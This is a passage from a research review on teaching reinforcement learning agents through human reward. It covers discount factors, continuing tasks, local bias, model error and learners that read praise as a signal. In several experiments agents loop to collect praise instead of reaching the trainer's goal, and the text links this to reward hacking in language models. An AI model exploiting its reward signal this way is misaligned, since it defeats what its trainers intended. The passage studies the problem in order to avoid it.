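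If a myopic agent and a far-sighted one succeed about equally often, a designer might as well choose the myopic one, which is much simpler to build. But a trainer could teach a far-sighted agent what to achieve and leave it to work out the moves. For example, a trainer might give a reward of 1 when the robot reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. In a continuing task with γ between 0 and 1, the best policy for this reward takes the shortest route from every square, including squares and routes the trainer never considered. At γ = 0, the same reward would be useful only next to the goal.

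However, people may not teach this way. A trainer could instead give 1 for every move along a preferred route and −1 for every other move, which describes the route but not its purpose. Participants' accounts of their strategies suggested that some did something like this. Knox and Stone therefore could not assume that a far-sighted agent had learned more than a list of moves, so they tested the trained agents in two new situations. They included only agents that had reached the goal five times within 300 steps, and tested each with everything it had learned by the end of training.

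They first tested each agent from ten starting squares off the shortest path, giving it 100 steps to reach the goal. Agents with higher discount factors succeeded more often. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 agents reached the goal from all ten squares.

Value iteration explains how an agent can do this without any feedback on those squares. Suppose the agent is two moves from a path that its trainer praised, and being on the path is worth 50. At γ = 0.99, moving towards the path is worth about 49 even if neither move earns any reward. At γ = 0, the path adds nothing to the value of that move, and the agent can rely only on what the reward model has generalised from neighbouring squares. An agent could therefore pass the off-path test by returning to the familiar route and following it as before.

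In the other, harder test, Knox and Stone put an obstacle on the shortest path, two squares before the goal, so the agent had to find another way. They set the predicted reward to 0 for the two moves that used to lead into the blocked square, because the trainer had never judged those moves under the new conditions. At γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 agents reached the goal within 100 steps, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9, 1 of 12 at γ = 1, and none at γ = 0 or 0.7. Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between 0.99 and 0.9.

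Knox and Stone conclude that agents taught with higher discount factors learn about the goal itself, and they say such an agent might find a far better policy than its trainer had in mind. They also note that agents with different discount factors may have wandered to different extents during training, so some may have had more experience of the test squares and received more feedback on them. In that case, part of the advantage at 0.99 would come from wider experience rather than from planning.

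The agents that found a way round the obstacle may have done so for another reason. VI-TAMER has a complete map of the grid, which shows that the goal leads back to the start. If a trainer had praised every move along the route and given nothing special for arriving, the agent could have a reason to reach the goal anyway, because doing so takes it back to the beginning of the praised route. Its knowledge of the goal would then come partly from the map. The agent would be just as useful in a changed environment, but its success would be weaker evidence of what people communicate when they give reward. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by training the agent and then changing where the goal leads.

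The 10 agents that failed at γ = 0.99 had all learned to reach the goal reliably, and the planner could find the detour. A trainer can teach a goal to an agent that looks ahead, but her rewards may still not specify one.

### Later work on far-sighted agents

Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, reused the 30-square grid with an agent that searched ahead from its current square. Before giving any feedback, the trainer steered the agent to the goal once, and the program worked out a starting reward model from the route. At γ = 0.9 and 0.99, agents given this demonstration learned the shortest route in three or four trips, compared with five to eight without it. With the demonstration, the total number of moves needed for training also fell as γ rose from 0 to 0.99, so looking ahead made teaching faster.

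One of the researchers did all the training, with ten trials per setting, so the results show what an expert can achieve. An expert may also teach differently from ordinary trainers, who usually praise more than they punish. Between 61% and 82% of this trainer's feedback was negative, depending on the method and discount factor.

Other researchers have made far-sighted learning work by adding programmed rewards. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) had 50 people rate an agent continuously by moving a mouse over a scale. Their program adds each rating to the task's own reward and passes the sum to a standard algorithm that values future reward. In two of the three tasks, finding a treasure in a maze and catching an opponent, the agent loses 1 at every step and gains 10 when it succeeds. The ratings run from −1 to 1, so even the highest rating only cancels the 1 lost at each step, and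 the agent can't earn a positive total by repeating a loop. With ten minutes of feedback, the success rate was up to 30% higher than with the same kind of learning without human help.

These tasks combine a negative shift with a positive reward at the end, similar to the remedies Knox and Stone set aside. The combination is safe here because the programmers already knew which ending counted as success. It would not help a trainer who wanted to teach the agent to do something else in the same maze.

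A trainer's generosity can also change during a session. Ji and Chen (*Pref-GUIDE*, 2025) reused the ratings from the same 50 people and found that similar behaviour often received very different ratings at different times. They suggest that people reward exploration early and later expect the agent to head for the goal. Their program therefore compares ratings only within windows of about five seconds and treats nearly equal ratings as ties. If a trainer becomes stricter about everything over several minutes, most of these comparisons stay the same.

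Ji and Chen then fitted a reward model to each person's comparisons and combined the 50 models by vote. In both the treasure and pursuit tasks, agents that continued training on the result of the vote did better than agents with expert-designed rewards. Without the vote, the method did slightly worse than the original *GUIDE* in the treasure task with all 50 trainers included, so comparing ratings locally did not make up for every poor trainer.

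### What the continuing formulation costs

An agent that expects to start again has less reason to avoid an ending its designer regards as a failure. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) measured this with programmed rewards and simulated robots. In one task, a humanoid robot had to move forward as fast as possible. Whenever it was about to fall, the program returned it to its starting position and deducted 10 from its reward. With one widely used algorithm, an agent trained on the continuing version earned about 8.0 per step and needed 164 resets in 10,000 steps. An agent trained on the episodic version earned 6.2 and needed 1.4 resets on average. The continuing agent moved more aggressively because it could fall, take the penalty and carry on.

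A larger penalty can change this. In a separate comparison with the same robot and algorithm, raising the penalty for a reset from 1 to 100 reduced resets from 215 to about 2, with almost no loss of other reward. A person who teaches by pressing keys would have to convey that penalty through her key presses, and a single press may not be enough.

The constant-shift result also covers only which policy is best, not how easily an agent will find it. Naik and colleagues added constants between −8 and 8 to all the rewards in a continuing task where an agent decides which jobs to admit to a set of servers. The ranking of the policies did not change, but a standard learning algorithm performed very differently from one version to the next. At γ = 0.99, a shift of 100 adds 10,000 to the value of every state. An agent that estimates these values from experience can easily make errors larger than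 the small differences that determine which action is better. When Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward in their robot tasks, learning failed badly in nearly all the combinations of task and algorithm they tried. VI-TAMER avoids most of this difficulty in the grid world because there are only 30 squares, and it stores a separate value for each and recalculates them all many times between moves.

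Naik and colleagues propose that the agent keep a running estimate of its average reward and subtract it from each new reward. This removes most of the large component that all the values share, without changing how policies rank in a continuing task. Wan and colleagues found that one version of the method improved or maintained performance for every algorithm they tested. Both groups used programmed rewards. The average reward a human trainer gives may shift as she responds to the agent, so the estimate would have to track that shift quickly enough to be useful within a few minutes of teaching.

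## Agents that pursue their objective imperfectly

VI-TAMER had only 30 squares to evaluate, so it could nearly always find the best policy for its current reward model, and its behaviour showed which policy each objective favours. Most useful tasks are too large for an agent to find the best policy this reliably. The agent can work out only part of what its objective implies, and its learning algorithm determines which part. Even if an objective's best policy is exactly what the trainer wants, the agent may perform badly because its algorithm doesn't get close to that policy during the session.

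The same is true when a programmer writes the rewards. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) generated about ten million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava, and kept 5,000 whose best policy was the intended one. They then ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that improves its value estimates from experience, for 10,000 steps on each. The number of correct choices the agent made while learning differed greatly between reward functions, even though all 5,000 had the same best policy.

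### Why praise can keep an agent near home

Many common algorithms, including Q-learning and the tree searches in programs that play Go, mostly update the values of states that the agent can soon reach. Knox and Stone call this local bias. It is usually sensible, since an agent gains little from learning about states it will never visit. But designers often start every value at 0 and trainers mostly give praise, and under these conditions local bias can keep the agent close to where it began.

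Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can earn an average of 0.5 per step by moving around familiar squares. After enough updates, it values those squares at about 50, while a square it has never considered still has its initial value of 0. At the edge of the familiar area, a step outward earns 1 from the trainer and leads to a square valued at 0, for a total of 1. A step back earns nothing but leads to a square valued at 50, for a discounted total of 49.5, so the agent turns back even though the trainer praises only the outward step. The agent also cannot learn the rewards that would lead it to the goal until it gets there, because the trainer cannot praise moves near the goal before the agent makes them.

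This can happen in a continuing task whose best policy is the one the trainer wants. In such a task, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it does change the value estimates of an agent that is still learning. If a trainer adds 1 to every reward, the true value of every square rises by 100, while the estimate for an unvisited square stays at 0.

Punishment has the opposite effect. Sowerby and colleagues cite a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons of Q-learning with initial values of 0. If the only reward is 1 at the goal, learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states. If every step costs 1, it grows no faster than the number of actions times the square of the number of states, because trying an action makes it look worse than untried ones. Sowerby and colleagues confirmed the difference on a chain of 60 states. When they had a program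 choose a separate reward for each state in the chain, it made all the rewards before the goal negative, so that no intermediate state would be more attractive than the goal. Most people who teach by reward give mostly positive rewards before the goal.

### Local updates with live trainers

To test local bias, Knox and Stone built a variant of their algorithm called aVI-TAMER. It repeatedly simulates 40-move paths from the agent's current square and updates only the moves along those paths, whereas the original sweeps through the whole grid. The rest of the teaching loop is the same. They compared three groups at γ = 0.99: full sweeps in the continuing task (22 trainers), local updates in the continuing task (19) and local updates in the episodic task (18).

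In the continuing task, agents with full sweeps took a median of 70 steps to first reach the goal, or just under a minute of teaching. Agents with local updates took a median of 250 steps, or more than three minutes (p < 0.0001), and were much less likely to reach the goal ten times within the 450 steps allowed (p = 0.0001).

The local version also did less computing, with a median of 589 updates per move against 4,800 for full sweeps, but Knox and Stone doubt that this explains the gap. Each square has four possible moves, so four times as many updates would extend the exhaustive part of the search by less than one move. They also replayed four recorded sessions through both algorithms, with the same moves and feedback, and stopped each at the first step where the reward model favoured the shortest route. The trainer had by then given enough feedback, but even with 1,000 simulated paths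 per move, the local version had often never updated squares far from the agent's past route, so their values were still 0.

One remedy is to start the reward model with high predictions, so that unknown places look attractive. Knox and Stone warn that too much optimism would send the agent everywhere, despite the trainer's feedback, and make it seem unable to learn. They suggest starting with mildly optimistic predictions or an estimate of the average reward, but did not test either. Subtracting a running average from each reward, as Naik and colleagues propose, should help in a similar way, because an initial value of 0 would then represent average reward.

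With local updates, the continuing formulation no longer had a clear advantage over the episodic one (p > 0.49 in all three comparisons). Training may have lasted better in the continuing task. Of the agents that completed a shortest-route trip among their first five, 4 of 11 later relapsed into worse routes in the continuing task, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic task (p = 0.0923). More positive reward was associated with less success in the episodic group (a rank correlation of −0.50), but not in the continuing one.

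### Mountain car as a continuing task

Knox and Stone repeated their sweep of discount factors on the 19 stored mountain-car models, this time treating the task as continuing, and got a more favourable result. They used the same algorithm, which looks at most three steps ahead and updates only the moves it makes.

Agents did better in the continuing version at every γ from 0.3 upwards, and each difference was statistically significant. The improvement grew from 4.7 steps per trip at γ = 0.3 to 153.3 at γ = 0.99. But performance still fell steadily as γ rose above 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9. The best average score came at γ = 0.7. It was about 8 steps per trip better than the score at γ = 0, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.246).

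The continuing version helped here but not in the grid with local updates, possibly because the stored feedback came from complete trips to the hilltop, so the reward models already covered the whole route. The agent also took some random actions, which may have helped by taking it to unfamiliar states. However, people teaching a myopic agent have no reason to make the full trip earn more reward per step than every loop. The poor scores at high γ could therefore come from local bias, from loops that really do earn more reward per step, or from both.

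### A nearer exit that counts as failure

Knox and Stone suspected that the episodic grid made up for its problems by letting a trainer succeed just by punishing every move. If every step gets a reward of −1 and γ = 0.99, wandering forever has a return of −100, while walking 19 steps to the goal has a return of about −17.4. So when the goal is the only exit, a far-sighted agent heads straight for it, even if the trainer never distinguishes good moves from bad ones.

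Suppose a pit five steps from the start also ends the episode. Falling into it has a return of about −4.9, which is higher than the return for reaching the goal, so the agent falls in every episode. To make the goal the better choice, the trainer would need to add a punishment of about 13 for the step into the pit. In a continuing task, punishing every step equally gives every policy a return of −100, so the agent learns nothing but has no incentive to enter the pit.

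Knox and Stone added a pit to their grid, closer to the start than the goal was, and told trainers to keep the robot out of it. They tested both algorithms in both versions of the task, again at γ = 0.99, with 59 trainers in four groups. The table shows how many agents reached the goal at least ten times in 450 steps. (The counts follow from the group sizes and the published p-values.)

| Planning method | Episodic task | Continuing task |
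|---|---|---|
| Full sweeps | 0 of 16 | 11 of 15 |
| Local updates | 4 of 14 | 7 of 14 |

With full sweeps, the continuing version was far better (p < 0.0001). With local updates it was only slightly ahead (p = 0.4401), although Knox and Stone had predicted the pit would widen this gap. They suggest that the pit may also have helped the local agents by giving them a nearby place to reach, from which they could learn about the surrounding squares before going on to the goal.

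In the episodic setting, the agents with local updates did better at the task than the agents with full sweeps (p = 0.0365), even though they were worse at maximising their objective. Knox and Stone write that "failing to achieve an undesirable objective can be better than achieving it". They suspect that the agents with local updates often missed the loops of positive reward that kept the agents with full sweeps away from the goal.

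The order is reversed in the continuing column, where the stronger planner had more full successes, though not significantly more (p = 0.2635), and its agents first reached the goal sooner (p = 0.0257). Better optimisation thus seems to help when the objective fits the task and to hurt when it does not. A designer who tested a new objective only with a weak algorithm could get a misleadingly good result.

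The evidence for this reversal is modest. The p-value of 0.0365 is one of twelve that Knox and Stone report for the experiment, and the two episodic groups did not differ significantly in the time to the first goal (p = 0.5222). Knox and Stone do not report checking whether these agents were following loops. They raise the possibility that, with a weak optimiser, a bad objective could outperform a good one, but in their own results the bad objective did worse, with 4 successes out of 14 against 7 out of 14.

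The experiment also does not show that weak optimisers are safe. Ten of the 14 weak episodic agents still fell short of full success, and the strong planner with the better objective did best. A weak optimiser may also only delay the failure, as happened with the episodic mountain-car agents at γ = 1. Researchers have a similar worry about language models, where they call the problem reward hacking.

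### Short horizons and errors in the agent's model

Other research favours short horizons for a reason unrelated to praise. Knox and Stone gave VI-TAMER a correct map of the grid, but most agents have to estimate from limited experience where their actions lead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that such an agent can do better by planning with a lower discount factor than the one its designer will use to judge it.

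For example, suppose an action leads one time in ten to a rich region that pays 1 per step forever. The payments start one step after the action. The agent has tried the action twice and reached the region once, so it estimates the chance at one in two. At γ = 0.99, being in the region is worth 100, and the agent overrates the action by about 40. At γ = 0.5, being in the region is worth 2, and the agent overrates the action by only 0.4. The mistake about the world is the same in both cases, but the far-sighted agent is much more likely to act on it.

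Jiang and colleagues describe this as overfitting, the error of fitting accidents in the data. At γ = 0, the agent's beliefs about where actions lead make no difference, so for given rewards without ties only one policy can be the best. As γ rises, more policies become the best one under some set of beliefs, until nearly every possible policy is. An agent choosing among so many policies can more easily pick one that suits only the errors in its model. If γ* is the discount factor used for judging and γ the one used for planning, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss in value is at most

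R(γ* − γ) / [(1 − γ*)(1 − γ)] + [2R/(1 − γ)²] √[ln(2SAP/δ) / 2n]

Here R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, P is the number of policies that could be the best at γ, and n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. The first term is the loss from being short-sighted, which falls to zero as γ approaches γ*. The second is the loss from model error, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The formula applies when the agent knows the rewards, but Jiang and colleagues also prove a version for rewards estimated from data.

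They then tested 1,000 random tasks with ten states and two actions, judging every policy at γ* = 0.99. The best planning discount factor rose as the agent got more data, but even with 50 short runs of experience it averaged no more than about 0.65. Similarly, in a tree search with an accurate simulator but a limited number of simulated paths, an intermediate search depth worked best, and the best depth increased with the number of paths.

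In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) reproduced the result for discount factors and found that making the agent plan as if it would sometimes act at random has nearly the same effect. This prevents the agent from relying on a long and precise sequence of moves. A moderate amount of randomness worked best, and the best amount fell as the agent's model of the world improved. This is a second way in which less thorough optimisation can help, although here the designer's objective is correct and the agent's model of the world is inaccurate.

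Noisy perception can also favour a shorter horizon. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2024) trained agents to balance a pole on a cart at five discount factors. With exact sensors, the highest discount factor (0.98) was best. With moderate noise, a lower discount factor could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task.

In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) studied a setting closer to human teaching, in which agents infer the reward function from examples of expert behaviour. The expert planned with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, but in all four grid tasks the agent copied it best with a lower one. The expert was a computed optimal policy, so the result shows that scarce data can favour a lower discount factor even when the teacher makes no mistakes.

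The best horizon also varies in recent systems that learn a model of their environment. The algorithm in *Theoretically Guaranteed Policy Improvement Distilled from Model-Based Planning* (2023) adjusts its horizon to its model's estimated error, and the horizon grew from 2 steps to 12 during training on a simulated hopping robot. *HaM-World* (2026) changed only the planning horizon of trained agents and found that between 6 and 14 steps worked best on each of four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four tasks was 9% to 86% worse than at the standard setting.

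A designer cannot choose the right horizon from a model's short-term accuracy alone. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained versions of one model, and the version with the worst one-step predictions was by far the best at reaching distant goals. The versions also differed in how much of the past they took into account, which may be the real cause of this result.

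Lowering γ is also a crude protection. In *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024) prove that it leads to the same policy as keeping γ high and blending every action's estimated outcomes with one common set of outcomes. This applies the strongest correction to the actions the agent has tried most, although the rarely tried ones need it more. The method therefore works poorly when experience is uneven, and *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) finds a similar weakness in agents that learn values directly. Teaching a robot one route usually produces very uneven experience.

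The model-error argument is easy to confuse with the positive circuits argument because both are reasons to use a low γ, but they concern different problems. An agent misled by model error overestimates its reward, and more data allows it to look further ahead safely. An agent in a positive circuit can have a perfect model and predict its reward exactly, so more data will not make it leave. Changing the objective, for example by treating the task as continuing, may make it leave.

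With human reward, the two problems can occur together because the reward model is also an estimate. A loop may look attractive to the agent because the trainer praises each pass, or because the model's estimates are wrong for squares she has never judged.

### Knox and Stone's recommendation

Knox and Stone recommended that if a trainer might want to teach a task with a goal, the agent should either learn myopically or treat the task as continuing, even when the task naturally ends. In 2014 they favoured myopic learning for practical applications, because they thought local bias was probably unavoidable in large tasks. They recommended far-sighted learning for research and expected it to bring the greatest gains eventually.

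Live teaching gave broader support to the myopic option, while the successes at γ = 0.99 came only from small grids for which the agent had a complete map. An agent that also had to learn its map would face the model-error problem as well as local bias. Knox and Stone describe far-sighted learning from human reward in complex tasks as an open question. Their recommendation applies only to agents that treat a trainer's signals as reward to be maximised.

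## Whether feedback is a reward to collect or a sign to read

Knox and Stone varied how far ahead their agents looked, how well the agents planned and whether the task ended, but every agent treated a key press as reward to collect. The woman in the corridor may instead praise a step forward to tell the robot that forward is the right direction, or that it is doing better than usual. Each meaning calls for a different learning rule, so the same key presses can lead to different behaviour.

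### Three learning rules for the same praise

An agent that treats praise as reward, as VI-TAMER does, maximises return. Praise for a step forward therefore also raises the value of a step back that lets the agent take the forward step again.

An agent can instead treat praise as evidence about which action is correct. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, call this an action-signalling learner. It assumes that the trainer has a target policy π* in mind, gives every candidate policy a starting probability, and applies Bayes' rule to the feedback so far:

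P(π* | feedback) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₀ | s₀, a₀, π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × …

Here f₀ is the trainer's feedback for the first action a₀, taken in state s₀, and so on. Each factor after P(π*) is the probability that a trainer with target π* would give that feedback for that action. In Ho and colleagues' version, feedback ranges from −1 to 1, and feedback of f is e²ᶠ times as likely after a correct action as after a wrong one, so the strongest praise is about 7.4 times as likely after a correct action. Neutral feedback is equally likely after either, so it doesn't change the probability of any target.

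If the agent starts with no preference between policies, its confidence in an action on a square depends only on the total feedback for the actions on that square. This learner also adds up feedback, but separately for each square rather than along a route. In the corridor, each forward step that the woman praises makes the agent more confident in going forward from that square and gives it no reason to step back.

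The trainer may also be comparing the action with the agent's usual behaviour. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, built an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this idea. It takes feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage,

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

which is how much better the action is than what the agent's current policy π would achieve from the same state. Here Q and V measure success at the trainer's task, not future key presses. COACH has no reward model and changes the policy directly after each piece of feedback f:

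Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, α sets the size of the change, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback therefore makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence has no effect. Dividing by π(s, a) keeps frequent actions from becoming more likely just because the trainer sees them more often.

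Collecting feedback as reward and reading it as a sign differ much less when an agent ignores the future. With a discount factor of γ = 0, the action with the highest predicted reward is the one the trainer praises most, which is usually also the one she thinks correct. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) points out that the two approaches can lead to different policies only if the agent values future feedback. This suggests another reason myopic agents did well in Knox and Stone's experiments, which is that they used praise almost as a label for the correct action. Raising γ made them look further ahead but also made them use the trainer's signals in a way she may not have intended.

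There is also a general argument against treating praise as reward. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) describe a toddler who keeps trying to open a box after her mother, who was encouraging her, leaves. If the encouragement were only a reward, trying would lose its value when her mother left. They argue that feedback works better as information about an action's long-term value, because the learner can keep that information after the teacher is gone.

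### Labels, mistakes and silence

The simplest way to use feedback as evidence is to count labels. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, assume that a trainer calls actions right or wrong and that each label is accurate with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels an action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is optimal is

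C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 80%, two give 94%, and one "right" and one "wrong" give 50%. The agent in the experiments also learned from a programmed reward. It multiplied the probabilities from the labels by those from its own experience and used the result to choose its actions.

They tested this in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, and compared it with a method that converts labels to numbers and adds them to the programmed reward. With an accurate label for every action, their Frogger agent beat an agent with no teacher by 45% of the maximum possible reward, compared with 11% when labels counted as reward. When only half the actions were labelled and a fifth of those labels were wrong, the gains were 22% and 5%. With the same imperfect labels in Pac-Man, their method gained 13%, slightly less than the 17% from adding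 labels to the reward, and a method that temporarily favours praised actions did better than both.

When feedback is read as a sign, nobody has to decide how much reward "that's right" is worth. For the added-reward method, Griffith and colleagues had to try several values, and the best was 100 in Pac-Man but 1 in Frogger. However, their teacher was a program that made errors in just the way the formula assumes.

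Human trainers also differ in what they mean by silence. A dog trainer who gives treats for good behaviour and never punishes may withhold a treat to show that the dog was wrong. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, built this into an algorithm called SABL. It assumes that the trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent with probability μ₊ when she thinks the action correct, and stays silent with probability μ₋ when she thinks it wrong. The probability of silence is then

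- (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ after a correct action
- εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ after a wrong action

The table shows this calculation for an error rate of 10%, with 0.1 and 0.9 as the low and high chances of silence. The last column shows how many training sessions Loftin and colleagues assigned to each strategy, out of 227 in two online studies.

| Trainer's strategy | Silence after a correct action | Silence after a wrong action | Sessions |
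|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and punishes | 10% | 10% | 93 |
| Mostly rewards | 18% | 82% | 125 |
| Mostly punishes | 82% | 18% | 6 |
| Rarely responds | 90% | 90% | 3 |

When a trainer mostly gives rewards, silence is strong evidence that the action was wrong. Policy shaping and the 2009 version of TAMER do not use this evidence. SABL does, and a second version of it also infers the trainer's strategy during teaching. In user studies, both versions of SABL learned from less feedback than algorithms that treat feedback as a number.

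The counts also suggest another explanation for the positive bias in human reward. Over half of the sessions used a strategy in which nearly all explicit feedback is praise, because the trainer expresses disapproval by saying nothing. An agent that adds up key presses would receive mostly positive reward from such a trainer, although she may disapprove of its actions about as often as she approves. But Loftin and colleagues' basic model treats each action as a separate episode, so an agent in it has no loops to exploit. Testing whether reading praise as a sign prevents loops would require people to teach a task with several steps.

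### Teaching a dog to follow a path

Ho and colleagues designed such a task on a three-by-three grid of tiles. A virtual dog starts at the bottom left and should go up twice and then right twice to reach a house at the top right. The other four tiles are a garden that it must avoid. In the first experiment, 39 people saw 24 different dogs make one move each, together covering every possible move. They rated each move on a slider that ran from an electric shock (−1) through scolding, no response and praise to a few treats (1).

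Afterwards, the participants judged whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of punishment and reward to nothing. Ho and colleagues used these answers to look for loops that the participant would consider rewarding. A loop on the path counted if both moves received positive feedback, and a loop through the garden counted if the participant had said that a dog would prefer that mixture, or a less generous one, to nothing. Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback with at least one such loop.

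A loop with a positive total reward does no harm if finishing yields more, so Ho and colleagues also calculated the best policy for a reward-maximising learner under each person's feedback. At γ = 0.99, this policy looped for 38 of the 39 participants.

The average rating over all moves was −0.03, which was not significantly different from zero. These people did not praise more than they punished, yet they still created loops. A bias towards praise makes loops likely, but loops can arise without one, so Knox and Stone's positivity explanation is incomplete.

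Suppose a trainer gives 1 for every correct move and −1 for every wrong one, and counts leaving the garden as correct. In the corridor, equal rewards and punishments were enough to make pacing worthless. But in the dog's grid, the moves up, up, right, down, down and left bring it back to the start with four rewards and two punishments, for a total of 2. The participants' actual ratings for this loop added up to 1.20 on average. A shorter loop through a single garden tile has three rewards and one punishment, so its total would be zero only if each punishment were three times as large as each reward. Average feedback over all moves is a poor guide to a loop's total, because the agent can choose a loop that consists mostly of praised moves.

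The continuing formulation would still help this trainer. If reaching the house returns the dog to the start, the correct route earns 1 at every step, and no loop can earn more. Ho and colleagues did not test this, because in their interactive experiments each day of training ended at the house.

The low average is also an uncertain measure of how people teach. Participants had to rate every move once, on a scale that the instructions described as balanced. In live teaching, a competent agent makes mostly correct moves, so an even-handed trainer will give mostly praise. But the cake-baking participants praised even a robot that was doing badly, so people may also have a general tendency to encourage.

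The kind of feedback made little difference. In a follow-up with 80 people, half used a scale with only physical responses, from a shock to a biscuit, and half used one with only scolding and praise. Loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the first group and 35 of the 40 in the second.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people withdraw the extra praise once a dog has learned the path. They had 37 people teach one dog that followed a script and improved from day to day. After two perfect days, the six-move loop still earned a total of 0.67 on average. With 41 new participants and seven perfect days, that total fell to 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. Praise for correct moves along the path also fell but remained clearly positive. Longer teaching may therefore reduce the reward for looping, but the dog in these experiments improved whatever the trainer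 did. A real reward-maximising learner might start looping long before it had seven perfect days.

### Teaching real learners of both kinds

In the third set of experiments, the learner responded to the feedback. Each of three versions had 180 participants, divided equally among six learning algorithms. Two were action-signalling learners with different starting beliefs, and the other four maximised reward. Of those four, two planned with a map of the grid and two learned the value of each move by trial and error, and one of each pair started with optimistic estimates. Participants taught for ten days, each of which ended when the learner reached the goal or had taken ten steps. In the first version, the learner was a dog that moved at random 20% of the time. In the second, it was a dog that made no random moves, and in the third, it was a child who had to reach the bathroom without walking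 on a white carpet.

In all three versions, people taught every kind of learner to stay mostly on the path, but only the action-signalling learners reliably reached the goal. The difference was significant each time (p < 0.001). The reward-maximising learners typically collected praise on the path and stayed out of the house.

The reward-maximising learners could have learned the task in the time available. When Ho and colleagues replaced people with simulated teachers who punished backward moves and rewarded only reaching the goal, all six algorithms learned it. When the simulated teachers rewarded each correct move, mainly the action-signalling learners succeeded. The results for human teachers resembled the second case.

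The experiments also strengthen the evidence that better optimisation can lead to worse results, which the grid with a pit had only weakly suggested. In all three versions, people had less success overall with learners that planned with a map than with trial-and-error learners. In both dog versions, they also had less success with optimistic learners, which explore more and so find the most rewarding behaviour more often.

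Participants did not reduce their praise for correct moves on the path when the learner exploited that praise. In the first version, they even gave slightly more to the learners that planned. This is compatible with Knox and Stone's finding that trainers became harsher as γ rose, because the two groups measured different things. Knox and Stone compared all positive and negative reward, which also depends on how often the agent misbehaves, while Ho and colleagues looked only at feedback for correct moves before the goal. A trainer can punish a pacing robot more and still praise every step forward as much as before, even though this praise is partly why the robot keeps pacing.

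The action-signalling learner could consider every possible policy on the nine-tile grid because there are only 2,592. In a larger task, a learner with no starting preference can still treat each square separately, but it has no information about squares where it has had no feedback, much like an agent with γ = 0. To find a way round an obstacle, it would need to assume that the trainer's preferred moves serve some goal.

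Ho and colleagues' other action-signalling learner did assume this, considering only the 398 policies that would be best if some tiles were good and others bad. It did somewhat worse than the learner with no preference because it began biased towards policies that treat path tiles as rewarding in themselves. An assumption about goals can help a learner generalise, but it can slow learning if it does not suit the task.

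### Teachers who praise any permitted tile

Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 people in the first experiment by their patterns of feedback and found two large clusters. The 15 people in one rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. The 16 in the other rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile and punished it for stepping onto any garden tile, whichever way it was going, a pattern Ho and colleagues call state training. Misunderstanding the task does not fully explain this pattern, since 11 of the 16 had mentioned getting to the house when asked what they were supposed to teach. According to the 2015 account, which grouped the data slightly differently, only one participant gave feedback suited to a reward-maximising learner.

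State training creates a harder problem than praise for progress does. Suppose the woman wants the robot to come to her without entering any room along the corridor, and gives it 1 for every step that stays in the corridor. Steps forward and steps back then both earn 1, so at γ = 0 the robot has no reason to prefer either. With a higher γ in an episodic task, it does best by never arriving. In a continuing task, every policy that stays in the corridor has the same return, 1/(1 − γ), so walking to her is no better than pacing back and forth.

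Interpreting the praise differently does not help either. For an action-signalling learner, forward and back are equally likely to be correct. COACH makes whichever move the robot takes more likely, but with two moves these changes cancel out on average. The woman's feedback contains no information about direction, so no choice of horizon or ending will let the robot learn from it which way to go.

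The trainer could supply the missing information by giving extra praise when the robot arrives. A far-sighted agent in a continuing task could use that praise from anywhere in the corridor.

Ho and colleagues suggest that these teachers may have planned to teach "stay on the path" first and the full route later, and may also have expected the dog to understand path and garden as different types of place. Both explanations are plausible, especially since each dog made only one move. A person who saw the same dog turn back repeatedly might start to object. All the learners in the third set of experiments learned to stay on the path, which is only part of the task.

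### The same move, judged differently

Action-signalling learners, SABL and TAMER all assume that a trainer judges a given action the same way whatever the agent has been doing. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog that had to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. They told participants that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight across the forbidden squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

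Every dog followed a script, behaving as described for two rounds and taking the alright route in the third. Participants rated each move from −50 to 50, and MacGlashan and colleagues compared the ratings of the first move in the third round.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the same move | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
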